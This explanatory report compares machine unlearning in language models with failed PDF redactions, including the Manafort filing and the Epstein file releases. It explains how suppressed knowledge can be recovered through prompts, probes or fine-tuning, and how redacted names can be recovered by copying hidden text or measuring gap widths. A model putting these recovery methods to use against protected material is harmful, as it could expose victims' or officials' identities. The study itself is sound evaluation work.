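# Whether machine unlearning deletes information from a model or only hides it, compared with failed document redaction

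## What it means to delete something from a file and from a model

Machine unlearning is any method meant to make a trained AI model lose chosen data, knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Researchers and companies have proposed it for personal data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. After unlearning, a model typically stops giving the answers it used to give, but it may still contain the information.

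The same question is easier to see in document redaction. *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), a guide from the US National Security Agency, defines redaction as the complete removal of specific visible content from a document. People sometimes draw a black rectangle over a sentence instead and publish the file. The rectangle hides the sentence on the page, but the sentence is still in the file, and anyone can recover it by copying the text.

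### How a file can hold text that no page shows

A PDF file is a collection of numbered objects, such as stretches of text, images, fonts, and descriptions of pages. It also contains an index, called the cross-reference table, which gives each object's position in bytes from the start of the file and marks the object as in use or free. A viewing program uses the index to find the objects that make up a page, then draws them.

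A PDF file can contain objects that don't appear on any page. An image can cover text. Software can mark an object as free but leave its bytes in place. Programs can also save a change by adding it to the end of the file, where the new version of an object overrides the old one without erasing it. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), written for the industry body that promotes the format, describes an orphaned object, a block of data naming the software that had processed the file. The latest revision no longer pointed to the block, so ordinary PDF programs never displayed it. The block was also inside a compressed section, where a plain text search would have missed it.

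Deletion from a file has a plain meaning. A file contains a finite number of objects, each with an address, so an examiner with the right tools can list, decompress and read them all, including those that no page uses. If the bytes that encoded a sentence are no longer among them, the sentence is gone from that file.

### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers inside the model. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. In pretraining, developers set the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text, comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller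 set of examples, usually to shape how the model behaves. It can train a model to refuse a question, whether or not the weights hold the answer. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that refusal alone does not establish that information has been removed.

During pretraining, each text slightly changes a great many weights, which a great many other texts also change, so the model holds no separate record of a text that someone could find and delete. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of Joe Biden having been the US president, a fact that models learned from news articles, books and casual messages, in many different wordings. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a training set can serve as a database, in which an engineer can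 find an example and delete it before training, but that no comparable operation exists once training has turned the examples into weights.

A model can produce some information that was never in any record. Bogen and colleagues separate observed information, such as a phone number printed in a training text, from latent information, which the model can derive. Suppose one text mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may then conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no text contains that statement. If someone asks for that conclusion to be deleted, it isn't obvious what to delete. Removing either text might be enough, but if other texts support the same inference, removing both might not be.

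### Training a model to lose something

Since nobody can cut a fact out of the weights directly, most unlearning methods train it away. The developer assembles a forget set, the examples the model should lose, and a retain set, the examples on which it should stay as good as before. Both enter a single quantity for training to push down. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as

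L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

L_forget is the model's average loss on the forget set. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, so worse predictions give a higher loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers this loss. Here L_forget has a minus sign, so training to lower L raises the forget loss and makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

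L_retain is the same average taken over the retain set. Its sign is positive, so training pushes the model to keep predicting that text well. The coefficient α sets how much this term counts. The method is called gradient difference when α is above zero. If α is zero, only the first term is left and the method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse.

The retain term is needed because the forget term has no natural stopping point. As p approaches zero, −log p grows without limit. Gradient ascent left running will keep lowering L long after the model has lost the target, and will badly damage the model's general use of language. Developers therefore tune α, or stop early, to get a low score on the forget set while keeping the damage elsewhere tolerable. Xu and colleagues give a more general version of the objective, in which the forget term can take other forms and an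 optional penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

Both terms measure the model's predictions on particular texts, not where or how its weights store information. The forget loss can be high because the weights no longer contain a fact, or because they still contain it intact but the model doesn't produce it in response to the forget set's wording. We therefore can't tell from a low L whether the fact was deleted or only hidden.

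### Removal, suppression and the retrained model

Strictly, removal means that nobody can obtain the information from the weights by any means. Suppression means that the model stops producing the information while the weights still contain it. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction between taking the influence of chosen training data out of a model and keeping chosen content out of its outputs. By their account, most unlearning methods for generative AI do the second. They make the unwanted output less likely after the model has been trained on the unwanted data, but they don't guarantee that the model could never produce it. A developer can also suppress information without changing the weights by placing a filter between the model and the user, although a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must itself be able to recognise Spiderman.

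Suppression is enough for some purposes, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that it is often what people asking for unlearning care about. A publisher worried about a chatbot reprinting its articles may be satisfied if the reprinting stops. Suppression is not enough when the demand concerns the training data itself, as it may under some legal duties to erase, or when others will obtain the weights.

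A method's label does not reliably show whether it removes information or only suppresses it. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classifies methods by intention and puts gradient ascent among those meant to remove information, while acknowledging that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies methods by effect and puts most gradient-based methods, the family that includes gradient ascent, under behavioural suppression.

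Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. That data cannot have influenced the oracle's weights. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as a procedure that yields the same probability distribution over possible weights as retraining does. This is a much stronger condition than matching a retrained model's answers on a list of prompts.

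Retraining a large model for each deletion request costs too much to be routine. Liu describes a cheaper method that splits the training set into N parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting data then requires retraining only the model that saw it, at about 1/N of the cost. But each model learns from only a fraction of the text, so the method suits small classifiers better than large language models.

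Even retraining a model from scratch without a passage does not guarantee that it will be unable to reproduce that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. After they deleted those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, the new model still completed about 40% of them exactly. Stricter filtering lowered the figure, but about 1% remained even after they deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. Many of the passages that the model could still complete under the looser filters had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Those that remained under the strictest filter were mostly patterns that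 any competent model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on different data with a model of 1.5 billion weights, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim in training.

Something similar happens with image generators. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, whose makers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. The training set held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it included people's own photographs, some showing Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey.

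"Deletion" can mean removing data or removing the information it contained. The oracle is trained without the chosen data, so that data has no effect on its weights. The oracle may still be able to produce the information, because other training data contained it or because the model can infer it. An unlearned model that occasionally produces a forgotten sentence has therefore not necessarily failed. The fair comparison is with how often the oracle produces the same sentence.

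### Who is checking

Whether a claim of deletion holds up depends on what the person checking it can do. Three kinds of access matter, and this report calls the people who have them the reader, the inspector and the trainer.

A reader sees only outputs, which are the page on the screen for a document and the answers to prompts for a model. A single prompt that brings the information back disproves a claim that the model suppresses it. Failed prompts cannot confirm that the information was removed, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited and the next one may succeed even after a thousand failures.

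An inspector can determine whether information has been deleted from a file by examining every object in it. With a model, the inspector can read all the weights and record the activity they produce as the model runs, but nobody can yet work out everything the weights encode. The inspector can still look for particular traces. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding internal features specific to a supposedly forgotten class of images and amplifying them as the model ran. For most of the methods, the model recognized the class again at a high rate. Scores based on outputs could not have shown whether the class had been deleted or suppressed.

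Failing to find information in a model proves much less than finding it. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to read information from a model's internal activity. Deeb and Roger noted in 2024 that probes found little in some unlearned models, even though cleverly worded prompts could still get the answers out of them.

The trainer can change the weights as well as read them, and so can run a relearning test: fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how fast, or how far, the lost knowledge returns. PDFs have no equivalent test. It is the strongest way to expose suppression, because a little fine-tuning may undo unlearning that itself took only a little training. But the result is hard to interpret. If the fine-tuning examples contain the forgotten facts, the model may have learned them again, and Deeb and Roger observe that no fixed number of training steps marks where recovery ends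 and new learning begins. One baseline is to give an oracle model the same fine-tuning. Another approach is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that cannot be guessed from them. This brings the test closer to Deeb and Roger's formal definition of removal, which requires that the weights share no information with the right answer. Here too, failing to recover the knowledge is weaker evidence than recovering it, because some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning.

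So all three can show that information is still in a model, but they cannot show beyond doubt that it has gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ranks claims of unlearning by how much access to the model they withstand, from behavioural suppression, which holds against someone limited to ordinary prompts, to true forgetting, which would hold against someone with full access to the weights. The survey counts true forgetting as an open challenge.

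Evidence about how a model was trained can sometimes substitute for evidence about the resulting model. For example, a developer can document that the model was never trained on certain data. The weights alone cannot prove this, as Liu explains, because different training sets can produce the same weights. A straight line fitted to three or more points that lie exactly on it, for instance, stays the same when one point is removed.

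### What a score of 25% means

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from multiple-choice tests, often with four options per question. On such a test, a model with no relevant knowledge should average 25% by guessing. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. By this formula, a score of 40% means the model knows one answer in five, and 62.5% means it knows half.

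Small tests make it harder to tell remaining knowledge from guessing. Deeb and Roger scored models on sets of 157 questions, and pure guessing on a set that size will score between about 18% and 32% in 19 cases out of 20. Common sense can also raise a score, because a model that can rule out two absurd options out of four will get about half the questions right without having learned the facts.

A score near 25% also has more than one possible cause. The weights may no longer hold the answers, or unlearning may have disrupted the model's handling of such questions so badly that it answers at random regardless of what the weights hold. A score well under 25% is stronger evidence that the information remains, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in its weights still identifies that answer. If a model is always wrong on two-option questions, for example,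 the right answer is always the option it didn't choose. Gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the probability of the true text, can produce these below-chance scores.

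## Black boxes over readable text: court filings and the Epstein documents

A page in a PDF file is a list of drawing instructions. A viewing program carries them out in order, and whatever it paints later covers whatever it painted earlier in the same place. Suppose someone wants to hide the last word of a sentence and draws a black rectangle over it. The instructions for that part of the page might then be:

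```
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 700 Td (The meeting is on Tuesday) Tj ET
0 0 0 rg
170 696 48 14 re f
```

The first line is the text, with BT and ET marking where it begins and ends. The instructions between them choose a 12-point font, move to a position 72 points (one inch) from the left edge and 700 points from the bottom, and paint the sentence. The second line sets the colour to black. The third gives a rectangle's lower left corner, width and height, then fills it in.

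On the screen, the rectangle covers the word "Tuesday", but the first line still contains the whole sentence. When someone drags the mouse across the page, the viewing program uses the text instructions to work out which characters lie in the selected area. The rectangle isn't text, so it doesn't affect the selection. Pasting the selection into another document gives the full sentence, and searching the file for "Tuesday" finds the word. Text in real files is often compressed or written in a numeric code, but copying usually still works because the viewing program has to decode the text to draw the page.

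Some programs store the rectangle as an annotation, a separate object that lies on top of the page. This is even easier to undo, because a user may be able to select the rectangle and delete it.

A proper redaction removes the text from the file. One way is to delete the characters from the text instruction, so that the first line contains only "The meeting is on", and then draw a rectangle only to show readers that something is missing. The program must also discard the old version of the instruction when it saves the file, because a PDF can keep earlier revisions. Kaur (2025), in *'Redact' resurfaces with the Epstein files*, dates Adobe's effective redaction tools to 2006.

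The alternative is to turn the page into an image and blacken the pixels. An image stores one colour value for each pixel, so blackening a pixel replaces the old value and leaves nothing underneath. Nextpoint (2021), a company that sells software to lawyers, describes this as a fallback for people without a suitable redaction tool. A picture of a page contains no text to search or copy, so publishers often use optical character recognition (OCR), in which software reads the words in the picture and adds them to the file as an invisible layer of text. If the software reads the page before someone blackens it, the invisible layer will contain the words that the black box was meant to hide.

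Drawing a black rectangle over live text only hides the information, while deleting the characters or overwriting the pixels removes it from that part of the file. These methods can produce identical black bars on the screen, so a reader cannot tell from the page which one was used.

### Baghdad in 2005 and the Manafort filing in 2019

In 2005, an Italian intelligence officer died in a shooting involving American soldiers near Baghdad airport. The US-led military command in Iraq investigated, then published its report as an unclassified PDF with the classified passages blacked out. Readers discovered they could copy the blacked-out passages and paste them as plain text. Adhatarao and Lauradoux recount in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) that the National Security Agency acknowledged soon afterwards that hidden information in documents was a security threat.

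Lawyers made the same mistake in a US federal court 14 years later. Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, agreed to cooperate with Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in that year's election. Mueller's prosecutors then accused Manafort of lying to them. On January 8, 2019, his lawyers filed a response with several passages under thick black bars. The uncovered text contained little of substance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019). Guardian reporter Jon Swaine noticed that the covered text could be copied into a new document.

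The covered passages described accusations that prosecutors had not yet made public. The most damaging was that Manafort had shared campaign polling data with Konstantin Kilimnik, an alleged Russian intelligence officer, as Fleishman (2019) reported that day in *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump's Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data*. Another passage concerned a possible meeting between the two men in Madrid during the campaign (Michigan Public, 2019). The lawyers had meant to dispute the accusations while keeping them sealed, but accidentally made them public.

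Accounts differ slightly on who made the mistake. Nextpoint examined the file and concluded that the law firm had apparently drawn the bars with the markup tools in Adobe Acrobat Pro, which also has dedicated redaction tools. Smith (2019), in *How bad Redaction got Paul Manafort caught*, written for a company that sells PDF software, says the Justice Department might have added the bars. Both say the text remained in the file under the black bars.

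Better software had been available for more than a decade by then, but redactions still failed. Redaction on paper can fail too. Kaur gives the example of Sony, which disclosed confidential information about its PlayStation business in 2023 after someone redacted documents with a black marker pen.

### December 2025: two sets of files on one website

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial. In November 2025, Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the Justice Department to publish its records on him and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell, with exceptions for material such as information identifying victims. On the December 19 deadline, the department released 4,085 PDF files containing 9,659 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. Around the same time, it posted the records of several court cases on a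 website called the Epstein Library.

Within days, people on Reddit and TikTok showed they could recover blacked-out text by copying it, and journalists repeated the test successfully. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* blamed Justice Department officials, who appeared to have drawn black boxes instead of using Adobe's redaction tool. But the affected document the newspaper named was an exhibit from the US Virgin Islands' civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, so the file may already have contained the boxes when the department posted it.

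Peter Wyatt of the PDF Association published his analysis of the December 19 release three days later. He ran automated checks on all 4,085 files and examined a small random selection closely. In every redaction he investigated, the black box was part of the page image, with no text underneath. When the reports of recoverable text spread, he looked into a few of them and added a response on December 26.

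One widely circulated news photograph, for example, showed a page that he could match to a file in the release by its Bates number, a unique identifier that lawyers stamp on each page. Every page released under the Act had one beginning with "EFTA". Copying from that file gave only the Bates numbers and some garbled OCR output. In the other reports he checked, the recoverable text came from court exhibits without EFTA numbers. These exhibits had black boxes over live text, but they had been public before and were not part of the seven data sets he had studied.

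Cohen traced one of these documents to its origin for CNN in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands' 2020 civil racketeering case*. The Virgin Islands attorney general had sued Epstein's estate in 2020. In February 2021, the attorney general's office filed an amended complaint with the faulty redactions on the public docket. In March 2022, someone attached the complaint, still with the faulty redactions, as an exhibit in a related case. In December 2025, the Justice Department posted that case's whole docket in the Epstein Library. Anyone could therefore have copied the hidden words from the original filing for almost five years before the posts about them spread.

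Copying a PDF copies its instructions for drawing the page, so a rectangle drawn over text and the text beneath it both remain no matter how many times the file is re-filed. Printing and scanning the complaint at any point would have removed the hidden text, even if nobody intended to.

Wyatt and Cohen agree that the recoverable text did not come from the Justice Department's new redactions. Wyatt took the exhibits as evidence that the department had redacted badly in the past, while Cohen attributed the earlier error to the Virgin Islands. Cohen's account is better supported, because it identifies which office first filed the document and when. The confusion may have come from the labels, which mark the documents as exhibits of "the Government", meaning the government of the Virgin Islands, which brought the case.

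Wyatt's central finding is narrower than his follow-up suggests. In December he wrote that the department had correctly redacted the files in the first seven data sets, but he had checked only a small sample, and his original article warned that it might have missed exceptions. Even if one file in twenty had a faulty redaction, a random sample of 30 files would include none of the faulty ones about a fifth of the time. He had also not analysed the eighth data set, which contained 10,593 more PDFs and which the department released after he finished.

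### What the Justice Department said

On December 21, the department posted on the social network X that the redactions had been applied when the documents "were filed in the respective court cases back in the day", and that it had reproduced the documents as it had them. Raw Story's *DOJ scrambles to explain Trump redaction in Epstein files* shows that the post was a reply to a journalist who had asked why a letter published in 2024 with Trump's name visible now had the name blacked out. The Washington Times (2025) reported the post on December 24 as the department's explanation of the copying problem. The post fits Cohen's findings well, but it is not evidence that the department had looked into the copying reports.

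The U.S. Department of Justice made a more useful statement in a letter to Congress on January 30, 2026, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026). It wrote that it had generally produced documents in the format in which it had collected them, and that documents from third parties kept any redactions they had arrived with. The letter doesn't mention copying and pasting, but this practice could let someone else's faulty redaction through. The department also wrote that only documents with an EFTA number count as responsive to the Act, which supports Wyatt's use of that number to separate the new releases from older court papers.

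The letter accompanied a much larger release of more than 3 million pages, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million. More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers had worked on the material. A second group of 40 lawyers then checked samples of the first group's decisions, and prosecutors in New York and Florida made further checks for victims' names. The department still warned that reviewers would have been inconsistent, partly because the collection contained so many full and partial duplicates.

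Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, that the Justice Department had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files by February 2. Lawyers for victims had told a judge about thousands of places where names or other identifying details remained. The department blamed "technical or human error".

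Some of these failures resembled the earlier ones. Reporters could override some text redactions by double-clicking on them, and in others a thin line crossed out a name without hiding it. Sisak and colleagues don't say who applied the double-click redactions. The department may have made them, or they may already have been in documents from third parties, which would be consistent with the letter to Congress. Either way, the failures don't contradict Wyatt's favourable verdict on the first release, the only one he had studied, but they show that it doesn't extend to the next one.

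In many of the other failures, reviewers missed a name, or blacked it out in one copy of a document but left it readable in another. These mistakes had nothing to do with how a PDF stores text, and even fully deleting the name from one copy would have left it in the other. Unlearning can leave the same gap if the forget set includes only some of the texts from which the model learned a fact.

Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said the errors affected about 0.001% of the material. If he was counting pages, that would be 35 out of 3.5 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the department's withdrawal of several thousand documents, even if it withdrew many of them only as a precaution.

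On the day the department announced the withdrawals, the section of its website with public court records stopped working. That section had contained the kind of exhibits from which people copied text in December. The Associated Press asked why it was down, but its story includes no explanation from the department, so any connection between the outage and the faulty redactions is a guess.

The Justice Department's inspector general began an audit in April and promised to publish the results (Lowe, 2026, *Justice Department Epstein Files Compliance Audited by Watchdog*). The audit covers redaction methods and the handling of complaints after publication, among other subjects (DOJ OIG, *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance*). In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the Republican administration for "deficient redactions" that exposed victims' information.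 The committee presumed that reviewers had been working too fast (Associated Press, 2026, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*). Missed names did far more harm than black boxes over live text, which were not the main subject of either the committee's criticism or the victims' complaints.

### What stayed behind in correctly redacted files

The files that Wyatt examined closely had no recoverable text under their black boxes, but they contained other data that no page displayed. The first file in the release is a photograph of a handwritten sign, with part of the writing blacked out. Its PDF still stored the original and two later sets of changes separately. The first set raised the declared PDF version, and the second stamped the Bates number on the page.

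Earlier revisions kept in a PDF can expose redacted text. If someone had added the black box to a readable page in a later revision, an inspector could have ignored the last section of the file and seen the page without the box. The earlier revisions of this file did not expose the text, because the department had blackened the image before creating the original PDF. The later changes added only technical information and a page number.

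The first set of changes also contained the orphaned record, which named the software and gave the date and time of processing. The date and time matched a timestamp that ordinary tools could read. Across the release, 3,609 files had timestamps, from 2:32 p.m. on December 18 to 11:26 p.m. on December 19. Anyone can work out from these that the processing took nearly 33 hours and ended about half an hour before midnight on the day of the deadline.

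Wyatt found leftover comments too. A comment in a PDF is a line of code that begins with a percent sign and that viewing programs ignore. One comment in the first file also appeared in 3,608 others, and he didn't try to work out what it meant. Another file, a single page with the words "No Images Produced", still had a comment and a full record of title, author, subject and keywords. None of this exposed anything the department had blacked out, but it showed that the cleaning process had missed several places where a different document might hold something sensitive. Adhatarao and Lauradoux had found similar residue in many files that security agencies had tried to clean.

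The process was thorough in other respects. JPEG photographs can carry the camera's serial number and record when and where the picture was taken. Wyatt found no JPEG images in the release. The department had converted its photographs into plain grids of pixels, at low resolution and with at most 256 colours. Some pages that looked like scans were so clean and so evenly tilted that he thought software had probably produced them from digital documents. Converting everything to pixels removed the hidden data and the structure that might have held it. It also damaged material that nobody had wanted to hide, making small writing in the photographs harder to read and garbling much of the searchable text.

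Wyatt's inspection nearly went wrong at the start, when he ran two common versions of pdfinfo, a tool that summarises a file's properties, on all 4,085 files and got conflicting results. The first counted 209 files in version 1.3 of the PDF format and 3,875 in version 1.5, while the second counted 3,817 and 267. Both counted one file in version 1.4, and both totals were correct, but the counts for versions 1.3 and 1.5 each differed by 3,608 files, or 88% of the release.

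The second tool had read the version number at the top of each file and missed the change recorded in a later revision. A wrong version number does little harm by itself, but a tool that misses one change in a later revision may miss others, and someone who had used only that tool would have had no sign of a problem. The tools could also agree and both be wrong. Neither reported any descriptive metadata in any of the files, but Wyatt later found the orphaned records by decompressing the objects and reading them.

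Wyatt advises examiners never to trust a single tool. When two tools disagree about a PDF, examiners can see which is right by checking the file's bytes against a published standard that defines what every object means. Language model weights have no such standard, so when two inspection methods disagree about whether a model still holds a fact, researchers have to test the methods themselves, for instance on models whose training data they know.

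## Redactions that removed the text but left traces of it

When a redaction tool properly deletes a word, the other words on the line usually stay where they were to preserve the page layout. The gap is exactly as wide as the missing text, so a reader who knows the font can rule out every word that wouldn't fit.

In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) measured how much a reader can learn from such traces. They concluded that redacting a name, or any one or two words, from a PDF is not secure even when the tool deletes the text.

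### How a gap narrows down a word

Letters in most fonts have different widths, which the font file lists. In Microsoft Word's default version of Times New Roman, "m" is 1,593 units wide, "n" and "p" are 1,024, "a" and "e" are 909, "r" is 683, and "i", "l" and "t" are 569. In 12-point type, 2,048 of these units make a sixth of an inch. The width of "martian" is therefore

1,593 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 1,024 = 6,256 units,

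or about half an inch. "Templar" and "mineral", in lower case, come to exactly the same total. Each of the three words has one "m", one "r", one letter of 1,024 units, two of 909 and two of 569. Anagrams such as "tamarin" match too. A gap of 6,256 units could hold any of these words but not "machine", which also has seven letters but is 6,937 units wide.

In a font like Courier, where all letters have the same width, the gap left by a redaction shows only how many characters are missing. Digits nearly always have the same width in other fonts too, so Bland and colleagues left redacted numbers out of their analysis.

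A PDF can also shift single letters in steps of 1/6,000 of an inch for 12-point type. Microsoft Word uses these shifts because the letter widths it uses to lay out a page differ slightly from those in the font file. When someone saves the document as a PDF, Word adds up the differences from left to right along each line. Once the total passes three steps, Word writes a shift into the file and starts counting again.

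The position and size of each shift therefore depend on the letters to its left. If someone deletes a name from the finished PDF, the shifts later in the line can stay as Word calculated them with the name in place. Any guess at the name then has to produce those shifts as well as fit the gap. The order of the letters affects the running total, so the shifts can sometimes distinguish "martian" from "tamarin", which have the same width.

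Bland and colleagues spent months working out how Word positions text, then wrote a program that tests a list of candidate names against a redaction. The program works out how Word would have laid out each name and rejects any that doesn't match the positions in the file. It can test about 80,000 names per second on an ordinary laptop, but it can't find a name that isn't on the list.

### How many bits a redaction leaks

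Researchers measure such leaks in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Bland and colleagues found that a typical PDF from Word leaks about 13 bits about a redacted surname, which can single out one name on a list of about 8,000 (2¹³ = 8,192), such as a list of a company's employees.

Some names are much more common than others, which makes them easier to guess. Using voter registers from three US states, Bland and colleagues put the initial uncertainty at 13.1 bits for a surname and 19.6 bits for a first name and surname together. They then simulated redactions in newspaper text set in 10-point type and calculated how often guessing the most common name that still fitted would be correct.

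| Font and source of the PDF | Surname: bits leaked (of 13.1) | Surname: correct guesses | Full name: bits leaked (of 19.6) | Full name: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% | 13.2 | 16% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |

Calibri leaks more than Times New Roman because its letters have a greater variety of widths. In the worst case, a full name leaks 15.9 of its 19.6 bits. The remaining 3.7 bits are equivalent to about 13 equally likely names, which would give a guesser about an 8% chance of being right. The actual chance is 38% because some of the remaining names are much more common than others and some gaps fit only a few names.

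A reader may have a good chance of guessing the name without being able to identify it for certain. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported that surnames in 10-point Calibri from Word were uniquely identifiable in only 14% of cases.

### Redaction tools and public documents

Bland and colleagues also tested 11 redaction tools found through ordinary web searches. Two, PDFescape Online and PDFzorro, left the full text in the file. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-30351 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, once a PDFzorro user had "locked" a document after marking something for redaction, all later redactions in it were vulnerable.

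The other nine tools deleted the text but kept its width, at least approximately. Four of these also kept the shifts in the surrounding text, and so did Adobe Acrobat if the user delayed saving the file. By the time the study came out in 2023, the makers of PDFescape and PDFzorro had fixed their tools. Microsoft and Adobe had acknowledged that the attacks were possible, but the researchers knew of no changes by either company that would do much to prevent them.

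To see how often this matters in practice, the researchers searched about 10 million US court documents and found 6,541 names under black boxes that had left the text in place, spread over 710 documents. They also looked for properly deleted names in records released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports by government inspectors general, a historical archive and a smaller set of court papers. There they found 778 redactions that they could test automatically. This count is conservative because it includes only PDFs that matched their model of Word and only the first redaction on a line.

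The results on real documents were much weaker than in the simulations. For the 711 redactions in the Freedom of Information Act records, the researchers used a list of about 7 million names and variants. The program narrowed only three redactions to a single name, and the median number of remaining candidates was 494. It narrowed none of the 58 redactions in the inspectors' reports to one name. It did better on the nine in the historical archive, which hid nationalities, narrowing five of them to a single match from a list of only 509 entries.

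Nothing on the list fitted 421 of the 769 redactions from the first two collections, often because the missing text took a form that the list didn't include. The researchers also estimated that in about 17% of cases the program returned matches even though the right name wasn't on the list.

To check the method, they deleted some of the readable names from the court documents and ran the program on the result. The right name was always among the remaining candidates. In the two cases where the name was the only redaction on its line, 24 and 210 candidates remained. Guessing the most common of them, as in the simulations, would have failed both times.

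Bland and colleagues write in their abstract that they "effectively deredact hundreds" of real redactions. For most of these, however, they only narrowed millions of possible names to hundreds or thousands, and they advise treating the method as a way to rule names out. A few hundred names is still poor protection against someone with other clues. For example, someone who knows which office an inspector was investigating could compare the remaining names with its staff list.

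### What converting pages to images does and does not fix

Turning a page into an image before blacking out words removes the text and the list of letter positions from the file. Anyone can still measure the gap between two visible words, though only to about the nearest pixel.

Bland and colleagues estimated how much this rounding helps hide a name. They took ten places in court documents where a name appeared and put each of 235,560 names there in turn. On average, the names produced 2,017 different gap widths, or about 11 bits of information. At 300 pixels per inch, only 252 widths could be told apart, or about 8 bits. At 600 pixels per inch, 377 could be told apart, or about 8.6 bits.

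So an image leaks less than the original, and a coarser image leaks less than a fine one, but even a coarse image leaks something. The estimate may be too low, because it ignores the grey pixels at the edges of letters, which can show a letter's position more precisely. The page images that Wyatt examined in the Epstein release had no text under the boxes, but where a box covers a single word in a line, the box's width still limits what the word could be.

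If someone scans a page, runs text recognition and then redacts the file, the recognised text can preserve the exact width of the deleted word. Redacting before running text recognition avoids this and still gives readers a searchable document.

The safest remedy is to change the source document before converting it to PDF. NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) recommends deleting sensitive text in Word, or replacing it with a repeated letter such as X if deletion would upset the layout. Word then calculates its shifts from the Xs rather than the original name. But the guide also suggests making the filler the same size as the original, which still shows roughly how much text is missing.

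If the source can't be changed, Bland and colleagues suggest blacking out the whole line, or at least enough neighbouring words to make guessing hard. This helps less if a reader or language model can predict the neighbouring words from the rest of the page. In their 2023 paper, they called such predictions imprecise, but they were using much weaker models than today's. Some legal rules also limit these remedies by forbidding changes to any part of a released document except the redacted words.

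### Traces in files that someone had cleaned

Sanitization means removing hidden data that was never on the page, such as the names of the people who worked on a file.

In February 2003, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's security and intelligence organisations as a Word file that contained hidden data. A Cambridge lecturer soon discovered that much of the text was plagiarised. Richard M. Smith then extracted a log of the last ten edits, which Word stored in the file but didn't display (*Microsoft Word bytes Tony Blair in the butt*, 2003). The log contained four officials' user names and the locations where they had saved the document, including a floppy disk. That June, the government's communications chief had to explain the log to a parliamentary committee.

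The government published its next report on Iraq only as a PDF. Smith approved, writing that PDF files contain no revision logs and, mistakenly, that they contain no hidden author information. Adhatarao and Lauradoux later collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries, and a third of the files contained an author's name in their metadata, the descriptive information stored with a document.

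Adhatarao and Lauradoux sorted the files into four levels of sanitization:

| Level | State of the file | Number of files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete metadata | 16,199 (41%) |
| 1 | Some metadata fields missing | 13,956 (35%) |
| 2 | No visible metadata, but traces elsewhere in the file | 6,196 (16%) |
| 3 | No sensitive hidden data found | 3,313 (8%) |

They counted only the 9,509 files at levels 2 and 3 as sanitized. Of these, 6,196 (65%) were at level 2, which is why they reported that 65% of sanitized files still exposed sensitive information.

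The failures at level 2 had two causes. Someone had cleaned 1,237 of the files with ExifTool, which removes the reference to the metadata but leaves the metadata in the file. Adhatarao and Lauradoux recovered it from all 1,237 with a simple text search. The other 4,959 had never had ordinary metadata, but they contained other objects that could still identify the software used to make the files.

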